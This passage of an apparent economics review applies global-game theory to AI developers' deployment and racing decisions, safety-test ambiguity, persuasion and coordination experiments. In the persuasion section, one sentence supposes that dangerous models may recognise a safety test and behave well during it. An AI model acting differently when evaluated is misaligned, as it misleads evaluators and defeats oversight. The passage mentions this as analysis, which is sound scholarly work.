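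It is an equilibrium for both firms to deploy early and also for both to wait, but both are better off when they both wait. Choi and colleagues call the early-deployment equilibrium a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. If a firm that deployed before its rival kept 80% of the market, each firm would do best to deploy early whatever the other did, whereas at 60% each would do best to wait. A higher correlation between the firms' risks also encourages early deployment, because if one model is safe the other probably is too, and the firms will then have to compete for the market.

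The standard global-games argument can apply to payoffs like these, since the gain from deploying early rises from −0.06 to +0.04 when the rival also deploys early. Ui's theorem does not apply, because A1 requires that the payoff from deploying not fall as others deploy, and here sharing the market lowers it from 0.38 to 0.34. A2 is also a problem, because a firm that waits usually intends to deploy later, which is profitable only if its model is safe. Its payoff from waiting therefore rises with θ even if rivals' models do it no harm.

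The theorem does apply if competition hurts only the developers who hold back. Suppose that holding back in the linear game pays −0.1l, so that it costs a developer up to 0.1 as more rivals deploy. With y = 0.4, η = 2 and a true precision of 2, developers deploy at these rates:

| Payoff from holding back | Precision known to be 2 | Precision anywhere from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 19% |
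| −0.1l | 42% | 28% |

A small fear of losing customers therefore offsets about half of the fall in deployment that ambiguity causes, mainly by making holding back less attractive at every precision. Ambiguity itself also has a small effect, because a developer that holds back now worries that more rivals will deploy than it expects. If the possible loss exceeded 0.2, deploying would become the ex-ante Laplacian action at y = 0.4, and sufficiently vague tests would no longer guarantee a single, cautious equilibrium.

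### A crowded market

A rival's deployment can also be a reason to wait. The payoffs change if the two firms' models are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, the early firm keeps only 60% of the market, and the private test catches 70% of unsafe models:

| | Rival deploys early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploys early** | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| **Waits** | 0.32 | 0.15 |

Now exactly one firm deploys early. The other learns from its rival's experience whether its own model is safe, and that knowledge is worth more than the market share it gives up by waiting. Choi and colleagues show that this free-riding can leave fewer firms deploying early than would be best even for the industry. They find that a rival's deployment encourages a firm to deploy when private tests reveal more than the rival's experience would. Better safety tests may therefore make waiting more informative and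 also remove one of the reasons to let another firm go first.

When one developer's release makes a rival's less profitable, deployment decisions are no longer strategic complements, and the usual argument for a single equilibrium does not apply. Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 0 from holding back and θ − l from deploying, where l is 1 if the rival deploys and 0 otherwise. If both know that θ is 0.6, either developer can deploy while the other stays out, and the theory does not determine which. Adding private signals may still leave more than one equilibrium. With a flat prior and test errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which each developer deploys when its signal is above 0.5. In another, one developer deploys when its signal is above 0.19 and the other only when its signal is above 0.81, and the roles can be reversed.

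Improving the tests makes this worse. With errors of 0.05, the two cutoffs in the lopsided equilibria move to almost exactly 0 and 1, because each developer can be nearly certain of what the other has seen and can rely on it to play its part. Only when the errors exceed about 0.56 is the common cutoff the sole equilibrium. With strategic complements and a flat prior, by contrast, there was a single equilibrium however noisy the tests were. (In a very large market, the ambiguity over roles matters less. If everyone knows that θ is 0.6, 60% of developers deploy in equilibrium, whoever they are.)

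### Whether caution spreads

The kind of market a company is in determines whether a rule that restrains it also restrains its rivals. Suppose a regulator charges developer A 0.4 for releasing a model and charges its rivals nothing.

| Type of market | A's cutoff | B's cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Complements (deploying pays θ + l − 1), errors of 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.79 | 0.50 to 0.61 |
| Complements, errors of 0.05 | 0.50 to 0.72 | 0.50 to 0.68 |
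| Crowded (deploying pays θ − l), errors of 0.6 | 0.50 to 1.33 | 0.50 to 0.07 |

With strategic complements, B becomes more cautious even though its own costs have not changed, and with accurate tests it becomes almost as cautious as A. In the crowded market, the same charge leads B to release nearly anything its test does not show to be dangerous. A government that regulates only its own companies would need to know which of these markets they are in.

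Models in which firms act over time give less uniform results. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, stopping is irreversible and each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm's response to its rival stopping depends on how far the technology has advanced. Before a certain point, the firm continues for a while, since it can gain a lead at an acceptable risk. If the rival stops at that point, the firm stops immediately too. Either firm can therefore stop there without fear of being overtaken, and no equilibrium takes the technology any further.

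That ceiling can still be high. In one of their examples, firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with their technology. With the parameters from one of their charts, firms that split the prize evenly regardless of their technology stop after about 1.0 unit of development time. When better technology wins a larger share, the leading firm stops between 1.9 and 3.5. Competition thus delays the halt considerably, even when both firms are rational and fully informed.

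Unequal positions can stop caution from spreading. Roussel and colleagues find that two evenly matched states are the most tempted to race, because cutting corners could decide who wins. When one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, while the other races because the pause gives it a chance to catch up. They call this outcome subversion. Ui's theorem does not cover this case because it gives all players the same payoffs, though it allows their tests to differ in quality.

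In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firm that is behind also races while the leader may slow down, but the outcome can be better because firms can adjust their speed at any time. Once the laggard catches up, both can keep pace with the advance of safety research, so the leader's restraint can lead to lasting safety even though the laggard races at first. If the laggard would keep racing after catching up, the leader gives up its lead for only a brief period of safety. In one of the paper's examples, slowing down against such a rival is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, a small difference but enough to make racing an equilibrium.

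### What keeps developers from racing

In the same paper, firms hold back mainly because a breach would start a race. Two tied firms keep pace with safety research as long as both have always done so, and race forever after either departs from this. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races, but it works only if a race would be dangerous enough for both firms to prefer pacing. The danger is expressed as a disaster rate. With one set of parameters, pacing is not an equilibrium if the rate is below 0.5, and both pacing and racing are equilibria between 0.5 and 1. Above 1, racing in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium.

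Repeated moves therefore give firms a reason for restraint that a single deployment decision lacks, but they don't lead to a unique prediction. Between 0.5 and 1, the outcome still depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain.

The more dangerous a race would be, the longer firms can hide their internal models before the threat of a race fails. With a constant disaster rate of 0.7 whenever capabilities exceed the safety threshold, and a discount rate of 3, the paper's formula implies that pacing survives only if internal models stay hidden for less than about 0.20 units of time. At a disaster rate of 0.9, the limit rises to 0.61. The paper suggests that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator track their internal research.

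Fudenberg and Koh find that detecting a rival's stop faster is not always better when stopping is permanent and each firm suspects that the other may never stop. A firm that expects to learn quickly whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for confirmation before stopping. If both firms reason this way, neither stops first. Better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and a larger improvement can restore it by making it safe enough for a firm to stop alone.

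Their model also suggests that ambiguity about monitoring favours recklessness, just as ambiguity kept a dangerous model in use in the halt game. If a firm's rival will race until it detects a stop, the value of stopping first rises with the speed of detection. The value of both firms racing forever does not depend on that speed, so racing is the constant-payoff action. A maxmin firm therefore evaluates stopping at the slowest detection speed it cannot rule out. If that speed is low enough, racing forever is an equilibrium even when detection is actually fast.

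Changing the payoffs is an alternative to threats. Tan calculates that private liability would close the suicide region if it reached twice the cost of ruin to each player, which is the total cost to both. Sharing enough of the prize with the loser would also work, because it reduces the gain from going first. As Tan acknowledges, liability is weak here because nobody can collect damages after an existential disaster. It can deter developers only through what they expect beforehand.

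Choi and colleagues derive a smaller liability because they also count the benefits that developers do not capture. If a safe model is worth as much to consumers as to its developer, a liability of half the social damage gives a monopolist the right incentives. Two competing firms may still deploy too early under that liability, unless something also reduces the advantage of moving first.

Changing the number of firms could also affect the risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk of disaster if one of them succeeds. Above a critical market size, firms race even though success has a negative expected value. The 1/n effect in the linear game also favours concentration, but there the reason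 is that each developer in a large group expects somebody else to cause the harm anyway. Neither analysis includes the costs of concentration to customers.

Fudenberg and Koh's two models assume that both firms know the relation between capabilities and disaster risk, while Ui studies players who cannot tell how far to trust their evidence. A developer facing an inconclusive safety evaluation must judge how far to trust it as well as decide what to do about the danger, and that judgment may determine whether the threats in Fudenberg and Koh's models are credible. If one firm reads the evidence as showing a disaster rate of 0.3 and the other reads it as 0.8, only the second would prefer pacing to a race, so it could not deter the first by threatening to race.

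## Theory: one developer's report that nobody can check

Ui's players each see a private signal whose content nobody chooses. When a developer publishes a safety evaluation of its own model, everyone reads the same message, and the developer usually wants them to react in a particular way. Readers who can't check the evaluation may doubt the quality of the test, the developer's honesty, or both.

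### An honest report of unknown quality

Suppose first that the developer is honest. It publishes a score z, equal to θ plus an error with precision ζ. The other developers already share evidence with mean y₀ and precision η₀. After reading the report, they share evidence with

y = (η₀y₀ + ζz) / (η₀ + ζ) and η = η₀ + ζ

If they know only a range for ζ, they have a set of priors for θ before they look at their own tests, and each prior has its own mean and precision. Ui's general model allows the priors to differ in the mean and variance of θ, as well as in the noise of private signals.

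Since holding back always has a payoff of 0, the theorem guarantees a single equilibrium if each possible ζ would give one if it were the only possible value. When the shared evidence is more precise, the private tests must also be more precise to ensure a single equilibrium, so this condition is hardest to meet at the highest ζ. Raising the highest possible precision of private tests helped to make the equilibrium unique, but doing the same for a public report can allow more than one.

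The table gives the equilibrium cutoffs when y₀ is 0.4 and both η₀ and the precision of private tests are 1. Without the report, the only equilibrium has a cutoff of 0.70.

| Published score, z | Report's precision known to be 3 | Anywhere from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 0.53 | −1.75, 0.50, 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 0.60 | −2.06, 1.16, 2.29 | 0.70, 1.16, 2.29 |
| 0.80 | −2.77 | 0.70 |

Readers treat the bad score of 0 as fully accurate and the good score of 0.80 as worthless. Because the range of possible precisions includes zero, a report that nobody can check can never make developers more willing to deploy. If readers knew that its precision was at least 1, a score of 0.80 would lower the cutoff from 0.70 to −0.29.

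In the middle rows, a report known to be good leaves three equilibria. At a score of 0.53, doubt about its quality removes two of them. The permissive cutoffs depend on the report's encouraging news, which may be uninformative. The strict cutoff remains because the report may also be precise enough to make an excellent private result look like luck. At 0.60, the permissive cutoff of −2.06 also disappears, but a new one appears at 0.70, so there are still three equilibria. Ambiguity about a public report can therefore leave a single equilibrium, but only for some scores, roughly 0.44 to 0.55 in this example.

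### Readers who disagree about the report

Readers may also each be confident in a different interpretation. Kuhle (2013), in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, studies a game with the same structure as the joint halt, in which the players start with different opinions about θ. Each player's prior has precision η, but its mean varies from player to player with a standard deviation of σ_μ. Everyone knows how opinions are distributed, and nobody changes their mind because of it. There is one equilibrium, whatever the other parameters, if and only if

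ξ/η² + σ_μ² ≥ 1/(2π)

If σ_μ is above 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, this holds even when private signals are worthless.

To see why, suppose that there are no private signals and that players now expect participation in the halt to be one percentage point higher. The halt then succeeds at values of θ up to 0.01 higher, which persuades players whose opinions fall in a band 0.01 wide to join. When σ_μ is 0.4, any such band contains at most about 1% of players. With more disagreement it contains fewer, so the increase in participation is smaller than players expected. Kuhle calls this thinning out the moderates.

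The same algebra applies when readers disagree about how much a single report overstates or understates safety, but not when they disagree about its precision. The disagreement has to be large. If the average opinion of θ is 0.5 and σ_μ is 0.4, about a fifth of readers have a best estimate below 0 or above 1, where the number of others joining wouldn't affect the halt.

A further report that everyone interprets in the same way weakens the effect of disagreement. With η = 4 and ξ = 1, a σ_μ of about 0.31 is enough for one equilibrium, but after such a report with precision 4, σ_μ has to be about 0.76. Disagreement can still ensure one equilibrium in some cases where accurate private signals cannot. Kuhle finds that enough of it does so when players can see a market price or a noisy measure of how many others have acted, although with the noisy measure a moderate increase in disagreement may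 add equilibria.

Ambiguity pushes players towards the constant-payoff action, whereas disagreement can push them either way, depending on the average opinion. Suppose that joining the halt requires a sacrifice equal to half the value of a successful halt, private signals carry no information and σ_μ is 0.5. The halt then succeeds when θ is below 0.77 if the average opinion is 0.4, but only when θ is below 0.23 if the average opinion is 0.6. Disagreement has this effect even if players are not averse to ambiguity, but only if they know that others see the matter differently and don't revise their own views in response. This is more plausible for rival companies with settled views on AI risk than for customers who have only just read a report.

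### Claims and proofs

The developer now chooses what to report. A potential customer thinks a model is safe with probability one half. The customer gains 1 from adopting it if it is safe and loses 2 if it isn't, and so adopts only if the chance of safety is at least two thirds. The developer profits from adoption whether or not the model is safe, and can announce a pass or a fail at no cost and with no risk of exposure. Economists call such announcements cheap talk.

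If the customer adopted after every announced pass, the developer would announce a pass whatever the test found. The announcement would then carry no information, so the customer ignores it and declines. There is no ambiguity, because the customer's probability is one half both before and after the announcement.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can convey some information if the two sides' interests partly coincide. In their standard example, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the developer wants readers to believe that θ is 0.1 higher than it is, it can credibly convey no more than whether θ is above or below 0.3. If it wants them to believe that θ is higher by 0.25 or more, it can credibly convey nothing.

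Results that readers can check are different because a developer's silence also reveals information. Suppose a test gives a score from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the developer can either prove its score or stay silent. If readers took silence to mean an average score of 3, developers with a 4 or a 5 would publish. Silence would then imply an average of 2, so those with a 3 would publish, and then those with a 2. Only developers with a 1 have no reason to publish, so readers can infer that a silent developer scored 1.

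This reasoning works only if readers know that a score exists. If there is an even chance that the developer ran no test, a developer that scored 1 or 2 can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no score to publish, and readers estimate a silent developer's score at about 2.6. If readers can't put a probability on whether a test took place, silence becomes an ambiguous signal.

### A developer that prefers an ambiguous test

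A developer may also commit to a test before knowing the result, for example by hiring an outside laboratory that will publish whatever it finds. Beauchêne, Li and Li (2018), in *Ambiguous Persuasion*, ask when a sender who does this gains by making the test ambiguous. Their example, which applies easily to AI, is a drug company that sponsors research on a cheaper generic competitor.

Developer A's customers are considering a rival's new model. Staying with A has a payoff of 0, and switching has a payoff of 1 if the rival's model is safe and -2 if it is unsafe. Customers think it is safe with probability 0.8, so switching has an expected payoff of 0.4, and they would all switch without further evidence. A sponsors a test of the rival's model.

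With a clear test, A does best if every unsafe model and half of the safe ones fail. A model that fails is then safe with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, which leaves customers indifferent between staying and leaving, and we assume they stay. The model fails 60% of the time, so A keeps its customers that often.

A can do better with a test whose results customers don't know how to interpret. Suppose the test has two versions, one that safe models pass and unsafe models fail, and one with the results reversed. Customers have no idea which version the laboratory used. Whatever the result, updating prior by prior leaves them with two possibilities, that the model is certainly safe and that it is certainly unsafe. The worst case for switching is a loss of 2, so maxmin customers always stay with A.

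A less extreme test, whose chance of giving the right verdict could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, is enough. But customers do have to fear that a pass might be bad news. That fear would be odd for most products but is less so for AI, because more dangerous models might also be better at recognising a test and behaving well during it.

Beauchêne and colleagues prove that this strategy works whenever the sender's preferred action is also the one with the best worst case for the receiver. It doesn't help a developer that wants its own model adopted. In the cheap-talk example, where the chance of safety starts at one half, a clear test can secure adoption 75% of the time by passing every safe model and half of the unsafe ones. An ambiguous test can't do better, because a maxmin customer adopts only if a pass implies at least a two-thirds chance of safety under every version of the test, and no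 version that meets this standard can pass more than 75% of models. Developers therefore have a reason to want clear tests of models they are trying to launch and ambiguous tests of alternatives that customers might choose instead.

### Whether customers would fall for it

The strategy exploits maxmin players' change of plan, described in an earlier section. Before the test, the best plan for A's customers is to switch whatever the result, and this plan is worth 0.4 under both versions. Once they see a result, they abandon the plan and end up with 0.

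If customers kept to the plan that was best beforehand, A's advantage would disappear. *Ambiguous Persuasion: An Ex-Ante Formulation* (2020) proves that when both sides use maxmin and the receiver keeps to such a plan, an ambiguous test is worth no more to the sender than the best clear one. *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity* (2025) extends the result to cases with two states and two actions in which both sides are also unsure of the prior.

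*A Note on Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Persuasion* (2019) defends the original result by giving the receiver a larger, rectangular set of beliefs, under which the same behaviour is consistent. But in the example above, the larger set would have to include the possibility that a pass and a fail both mean an unsafe model, which contradicts the 80% chance of safety that customers started with.

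Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, find that an ambiguous test can still help a sender facing a consistent receiver if the sender is not too averse to ambiguity. In their example, a bank regulator designs a stress test for an investor with three options, one of which is a speculative investment the regulator wants to prevent. The best clear test is equivalent to using a fully informative test three quarters of the time and a useless one otherwise. Any more information would lead the investor to speculate after bad news. If the investor doesn't know which test is in use and dislikes that ambiguity, it acts as if the useless test were more likely than it is. The regulator can then use the informative test more often, and both gain.

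Cheng and colleagues prove that the sender never gains from this when the receiver has only two actions. A consistent company that can only deploy or hold back is therefore safe from this kind of manipulation, but one that can also run a limited trial might not be. All of these papers consider a single receiver, so they leave out how ambiguity affects what readers expect of one another.

### When the choice to speak is itself a signal

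An announcement with no direct effect on payoffs can still matter when it has many readers, even if none of them believes it. If there are several equilibria, readers might use the announcement to choose one, much as drivers with no rule of the road could follow any sign they had all seen. It cannot serve this purpose when there is only one equilibrium.

A costly action can do more than a report nobody can check, because it reveals something about whoever takes it. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) adds a first move to a game like the joint halt. In an AI version, a developer knows how safe its model is, and customers with private signals decide whether to drop it. The developer has to withdraw the model if the share of customers leaving exceeds θ. A customer that leaves pays r, and receives 1 if the developer withdraws the model. Before customers decide, the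 developer can raise r, perhaps by offering discounts to those who stay.

If r is fixed at 0.5, there is one equilibrium, and the model survives when θ is above 0.5. Raising r would not simply lower this threshold, because customers will ask why the developer raised it. Suppose that raising r by some amount reduces the developer's payoff by the same amount, that a surviving model adds θ minus the share of customers who leave, and that customers' signals are off by at most 0.1.

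In one equilibrium, customers ignore discounts, so no developer offers any, and the threshold stays at 0.5. In another, developers with θ between 0.20 and 0.32 raise r to 0.7, and no customer leaves a developer that does. Below 0.20, saving the model isn't worth the cost. Above 0.32, so few customers would leave without a discount that offering one isn't worthwhile. In this equilibrium, the model survives whenever θ is above 0.20. Other discounts support other equilibria, with thresholds anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

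Angeletos and colleagues show that several equilibria remain when each player sees the first move only through private noise. The second equilibrium depends more on what the discount reveals than on its effect on customers who leave. An expensive published evaluation could therefore plausibly play the same role as the discount, even if readers couldn't check any of its contents, as long as they could see how much it had cost.

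Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, find that some predictions hold in every equilibrium. Weaker senders are more likely to fail, only those in a middle range of strength take the costly action, and the action becomes rare as the other players' own information improves. A sender that commits to a policy before learning its own strength can restore a single equilibrium. For a developer, this might mean deciding what it will publish before it runs any tests. Developers that expect good results may want to commit in this way, but weak ones are better off not committing.

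Two papers from 2025 continue this line of work. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) compares equilibria that require less and more burdensome signals. A more burdensome signal is worse for the senders that use it. If the other players have poor private information, the added burden benefits somewhat stronger senders that stay silent, because players then attack a silent sender less. If their private information is good, no sender benefits. If the AI industry came to expect ever more elaborate published evaluations, this might therefore mainly help developers strong enough not to publish them.

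*Public Communication in Regime Change Games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) models a government and an opposition leader who both spend resources to influence what citizens believe about the government's strength. Although the title refers to public communication, the messages shift each citizen's private signal, which citizens take at face value. A government on the verge of collapse stays silent because it would gain almost nothing by barely surviving, while the opposition leader still has a full prize to win and keeps campaigning. By analogy, critics would be louder than the developer just when a model's future was in doubt. Assuming that people are this naive might suit the general public, but rival developers and professional evaluators would surely allow for the sender's motives.

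### Disbelief or ambiguity

An unverifiable report creates ambiguity, leaving readers with a range of beliefs, only if they think it may be informative and can't say how likely that is. If they are sure the developer would have announced a pass whatever the result, they ignore the announcement and their beliefs don't change.

Suppose a model is safe with probability one half and its developer announces that it passed a safety test. With probability h, the developer is honest and its test is perfect. Otherwise, it would announce a pass whether or not the model is safe. Given the announcement, the chance that the model is safe is 1/(2 − h). A reader who is certain that h is 0 still puts that chance at one half, while a reader who has no idea what h is can only place it between one half and 1.

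These two readers make the same decision about whether to adopt the model but different decisions about whether to stop using it. In the table, adopting gains 1 if the model is safe and loses 2 if it is unsafe. Stopping loses 1 if the model is safe and gains 2 if it is unsafe.

| Decision | Reader who disbelieves the report | Maxmin reader who can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a new model | −0.5, so declines | −0.5, so declines |
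| Stop using a model | +0.5, so stops | −1, so carries on |

The maxmin reader disregards an announced pass when deciding whether to adopt a model but fully trusts it when deciding whether to stop using one. Refusal to adopt a model after a favourable report is therefore poor evidence of ambiguity, because a reader who simply disbelieved the report would also refuse. Reluctance to stop using the model is better evidence, and laboratory experiments with ambiguous messages can test for it.

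An unverifiable report thus creates the ambiguity that Ui's theorem needs only if the quality of the test is unknown and something, such as legal liability for false statements, makes it unlikely that the developer invented the report outright. An outside assessor that could confirm only that a test took place might replace readers' disbelief with ambiguity about the test's quality. For maxmin readers, that would make a halt harder without making a launch easier.

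## Laboratory experiments on coordination and on signals of unknown reliability

In Ui's model, players use cutoffs, allow for noise in the way the equilibrium requires, judge each action by its worst case and update prior by prior. Economists have tested most of these assumptions on paid volunteers, but usually not together. In some experiments people coordinate using signals whose accuracy they know, while in others they interpret signals of unknown accuracy on their own. Toshiji Kawagoe and Ui ran an experiment in which people coordinate using signals of unknown accuracy, but it remains hard to assess.

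Participants in the coordination experiments usually choose between two actions with neutral labels such as A and B. One action, which corresponds to holding back, has a fixed payoff. The other, which corresponds to deploying, pays only if the state is good enough and enough people choose it.

### Do people use cutoffs?

Several later experiments build on *The theory of global games on test* (2004), in which Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels had people play a version of Morris and Shin's currency attack. According to Szkup and Trevino's *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, fifteen people played together for 16 rounds, making ten decisions in each round before they learned the results.

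Heinemann and colleagues let some groups see θ exactly and gave others only private signals. *Information quality and regime change*, by Helland, Iachan and colleagues, reports that participants tended to use cutoffs in both cases. The theory predicts cutoffs with private signals but allows many other patterns when everyone knows θ, so people seem to find cutoffs natural even when the theory doesn't require them. Participants were also more cautious with private signals than when they knew θ, although the theory predicts the reverse for payoffs like these.

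Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007), in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, made the reasoning easier by using a two-player game with so few possible signals that four rounds of deleting dominated strategies lead to the equilibrium. In the main version, people's choices converged to the prediction, but only after enough experience. In a second version, where earlier experiments had suggested that people would learn to do something else, some sessions had still not reached equilibrium after 50 periods.

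Cabrales and colleagues conclude that people were learning from results. They also ran both games with the payoffs known to everyone, and the choices were similar enough to suggest that people are drawn to the risk-dominant action even without uncertainty about payoffs. So the theory can predict the right outcome even though few participants follow its reasoning. An analyst can rely on this only if the players get to practise, and a developer deciding whether to release the first model of a new kind has had no practice rounds.

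### Noise made people more cautious

Helland and colleagues tested the effect of less accurate signals. They recruited 160 students in Norway, who played eight rounds of ten decisions each in groups of ten. The state θ could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and private signals were off by up to 10 in half the groups and by up to 20 in the others. Holding back paid 20. Deploying paid θ if enough of the group deployed and nothing otherwise. The number needed was 10(80 − θ)/60, rounded up, so five people had to deploy at θ = 50 but only two at θ = 70.

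In this game, success is worth more when θ is higher, while the loss from failure is fixed. Iachan and Nenov showed that with such payoffs, less accurate signals should make people more willing to deploy. The predicted cutoff falls from 41.4 with small signal errors to 37.8 with large ones.

About nine in ten participants behaved consistently with a sensible cutoff, but more noise raised the average cutoff when it was predicted to lower it. In the first round, the average was 37.1 with small errors and 42.8 with large ones, a rise of 5.7 instead of the predicted fall of 3.6. With only eight groups at each noise level, there is modest evidence that noise made people more cautious (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test) and stronger evidence that its effect differed from the prediction (p = 0.03). Cutoffs at the two noise levels moved somewhat closer in later rounds, though an analysis of all the rounds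 gave similar results.

Szkup and Trevino found a larger reversal in a two-player game. Their 202 participants, all New York University students, each played 50 rounds with the same partner. Holding back paid 0. Deploying cost 18 and returned θ if it succeeded. It succeeded if both players deployed and θ was above 0, or if θ was at least 100. Everyone knew that θ had a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 50. The table gives the cutoffs from the last 25 rounds. In some sessions, participants also had to state their beliefs about θ and their partner.

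| Standard deviation of signal errors | Predicted cutoff | Observed | Observed when people also stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Several equilibria | 22.1 | Not tested |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

One benchmark for these numbers is the risk-dominant cutoff, 36. At that value of θ, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to deploy or hold back expects a return from deploying that equals its cost of 18. The other benchmark is the cutoff that is best for the pair, 18, since deploying together is worthwhile at any higher value. In theory, people with very accurate signals should have cutoffs close to 36, while those with noisy signals should rely more on the encouraging prior and deploy more readily.

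Again, more than nine in ten people used cutoffs, and the cutoffs moved in the direction opposite to the equilibrium prediction. As signals became accurate, people approached the cutoff that was best for the pair, which was 18. When they knew θ exactly, over three quarters of them used it. With a standard deviation of 1, participants earned 34.5 tokens on average, against 23.6 if everyone had followed the equilibrium. With a standard deviation of 20, they earned slightly less than in equilibrium. Cutoffs were similar in a further test with accurate signals and a new partner every round, which suggests that the good coordination did not depend on playing repeatedly with one partner.

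This is a problem for Ui's contrast between low-quality and ambiguous-quality signals. Deploying is the ex-ante Laplacian action in this game, so signals known to be poor should make people more likely to deploy, and only ambiguity should make them more likely to hold back. In the laboratory, however, people were more likely to hold back when they knew their signals were poor.

If the participants had known only that the standard deviation was between 1 and 20, Ui's rule would give them the highest cutoff for any standard deviation in that range. That cutoff is 35.3, well above the 18.7 predicted when the standard deviation is known to be 20. But people who knew it was 20 actually used cutoffs of about 36 to 41. If ambiguity raised the cutoff only to the level Ui predicts, an experimenter comparing the two groups might see no difference.

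### What people expected of each other

Participants' stated beliefs help locate the error. Szkup and Trevino paid 58 of their participants for accurate answers about θ and about the chance that their partner would deploy. The estimates of θ were good. When the signal's standard deviation was 10, people put an average weight of 0.97 on their own signal and the rest on the prior, close to the 0.96 that Bayes' rule prescribes for the signal. When it was 20, they relied on the signal somewhat too much, giving it a weight of 0.93 instead of 0.86.

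Their beliefs about their partners differed much more from the theory. Participants thought their partner more likely to deploy than the equilibrium implies when signals were accurate, and less likely when signals were noisy. These beliefs were close to how participants as a group behaved, so cautious play and cautious expectations supported each other.

Szkup and Trevino call these expectations sentiments and add them to the standard model with a number, α. When the state is θ, the usual model with cutoff k gives the partner a probability Φ((θ − k)/σ) of deploying. They change this to Φ((θ − k)/σ + α), so a positive α means optimism. As the noise disappears, the equilibrium cutoff approaches

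18 / Φ(α/√2)

The cutoff is the risk-dominant 36 when α = 0 and falls to 23.7 when α = 1, because a player at the cutoff then thinks the partner has a 76% chance of deploying instead of 50%. The model fits the observed cutoffs if α is positive for accurate signals and negative for noisy ones.

This describes the behaviour well but does not explain why accuracy should make people optimistic. The belief data are also limited for the case that matters most for AI, since only 16 people stated beliefs with the noisiest signals.

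Szkup and Trevino suggest that ambiguity aversion may play a part, because people may find it hard to put a probability on what others will do, especially when signals are noisy. That would bring the result closer to Ui's strategic ambiguity, except that players would be unsure about how others reason rather than how accurate the signals are. Ambiguity aversion could explain at most half of the pattern. A maxmin player can become more pessimistic about a partner when signals are noisy, but has no reason to become more optimistic than the equilibrium implies when they are accurate, so the cutoffs of 19 and 28 with accurate signals need another explanation.

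### Limited reasoning as an explanation

Helland and colleagues attribute their result to people who think only a few steps ahead. In a level-k model, the simplest players who appear in the data expect others to follow a crude rule and choose the best reply to it. Players at the next level expect everyone else to be at that first level, and so on. Helland and colleagues assume that the crude rule is to always deploy, and they estimate the share of players at each level from first-round choices.

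| Steps of reasoning | Estimated share | Cutoff with small errors | Cutoff with large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22% | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| Two | 56% | 33.8 | 42.7 |
| Unlimited (equilibrium) | 22% | 52.1 | 51.7 |

The two-step players produce most of the change. They expect the others to deploy at any signal above about 21. With small errors, a two-step player who sees a signal of 38 can be fairly sure that most of the others have seen more than 21, and so deploys. With large errors, more of the others may have seen less than 21, so a signal of 38 is no longer high enough for that player to deploy. Averaged over the three types, the predicted cutoff rises from 34.8 to 40.2, close to the rise in the data.

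The model's fit depends partly on the assumption that people dislike risk. Without that assumption, the model would classify 71% of them as equilibrium players. It also attributes about 94% of choices to an error-prone rule that only tends to favour the better action, and this much room for error lets it fit many patterns.

Terri Kneeland had already shown in 2016 that limited reasoning fits the choices in Heinemann and colleagues' experiment better than full rationality does. It works less well for Szkup and Trevino, who could match their data only by letting the model's crude rule change with the accuracy of the signals, even though players who follow such a rule are not supposed to consider that accuracy. Risk aversion alone does no better, because to explain the cutoffs, the same kind of student would have to dislike risk when signals are noisy and seek it when they are accurate. Other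 standard models of imperfect play, including one in which people make more mistakes when mistakes reduce their payoffs less, also failed to reproduce the whole pattern.

Ui's result could still hold if developers' reasoning is limited. Suppose accuracy in the pass/fail game is between 0.6 and 0.9, success requires more than two thirds of developers to deploy, and one-step developers expect everyone to deploy. They deploy after a pass and hold back after a fail. Two-step developers expect everyone else to do this, realise that as few as 60% may have seen a pass, and hold back whatever their own result. If the shares in the table applied here, no more than 22% of developers would deploy and every deployment would fail.

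Two steps are therefore enough in that game. The linear game with accurate tests of known precision takes many more, so people who reason for only a few steps could end up far from its equilibrium. Their behaviour would depend heavily on the crude rule they started with, which for AI developers might be whatever the industry did with the last generation of models.

### The direct test of ambiguous signals

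Kawagoe and Ui's experiment used a two-player game between lenders. The available description of the design is Laskar's second-hand account of a 2010 version of the paper. The result comes from a brief description by Ui, who cites a 2013 version. Neither description includes the number of participants or the size of the effect.

The payoffs come from Laskar's two-creditor game, in which collateral is worth λ and the project needs both lenders when θ is between 0 and 1. Laskar reports that θ and the signal errors were uniformly distributed, and that the spread of the errors was the same for both lenders but known only to lie within a range. The theory applied to values of λ between 3/8 and 5/8, which keep the cutoff between 0 and 1.

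With the bias set to zero, the formula in Laskar gives the theoretical cutoffs for such a game. In this example, errors lie between −γ and γ, and rolling over the loan corresponds to deploying.

| What the players know about γ | Cutoff if λ = 0.45 | Cutoff if λ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| It is 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| It is 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| It is 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
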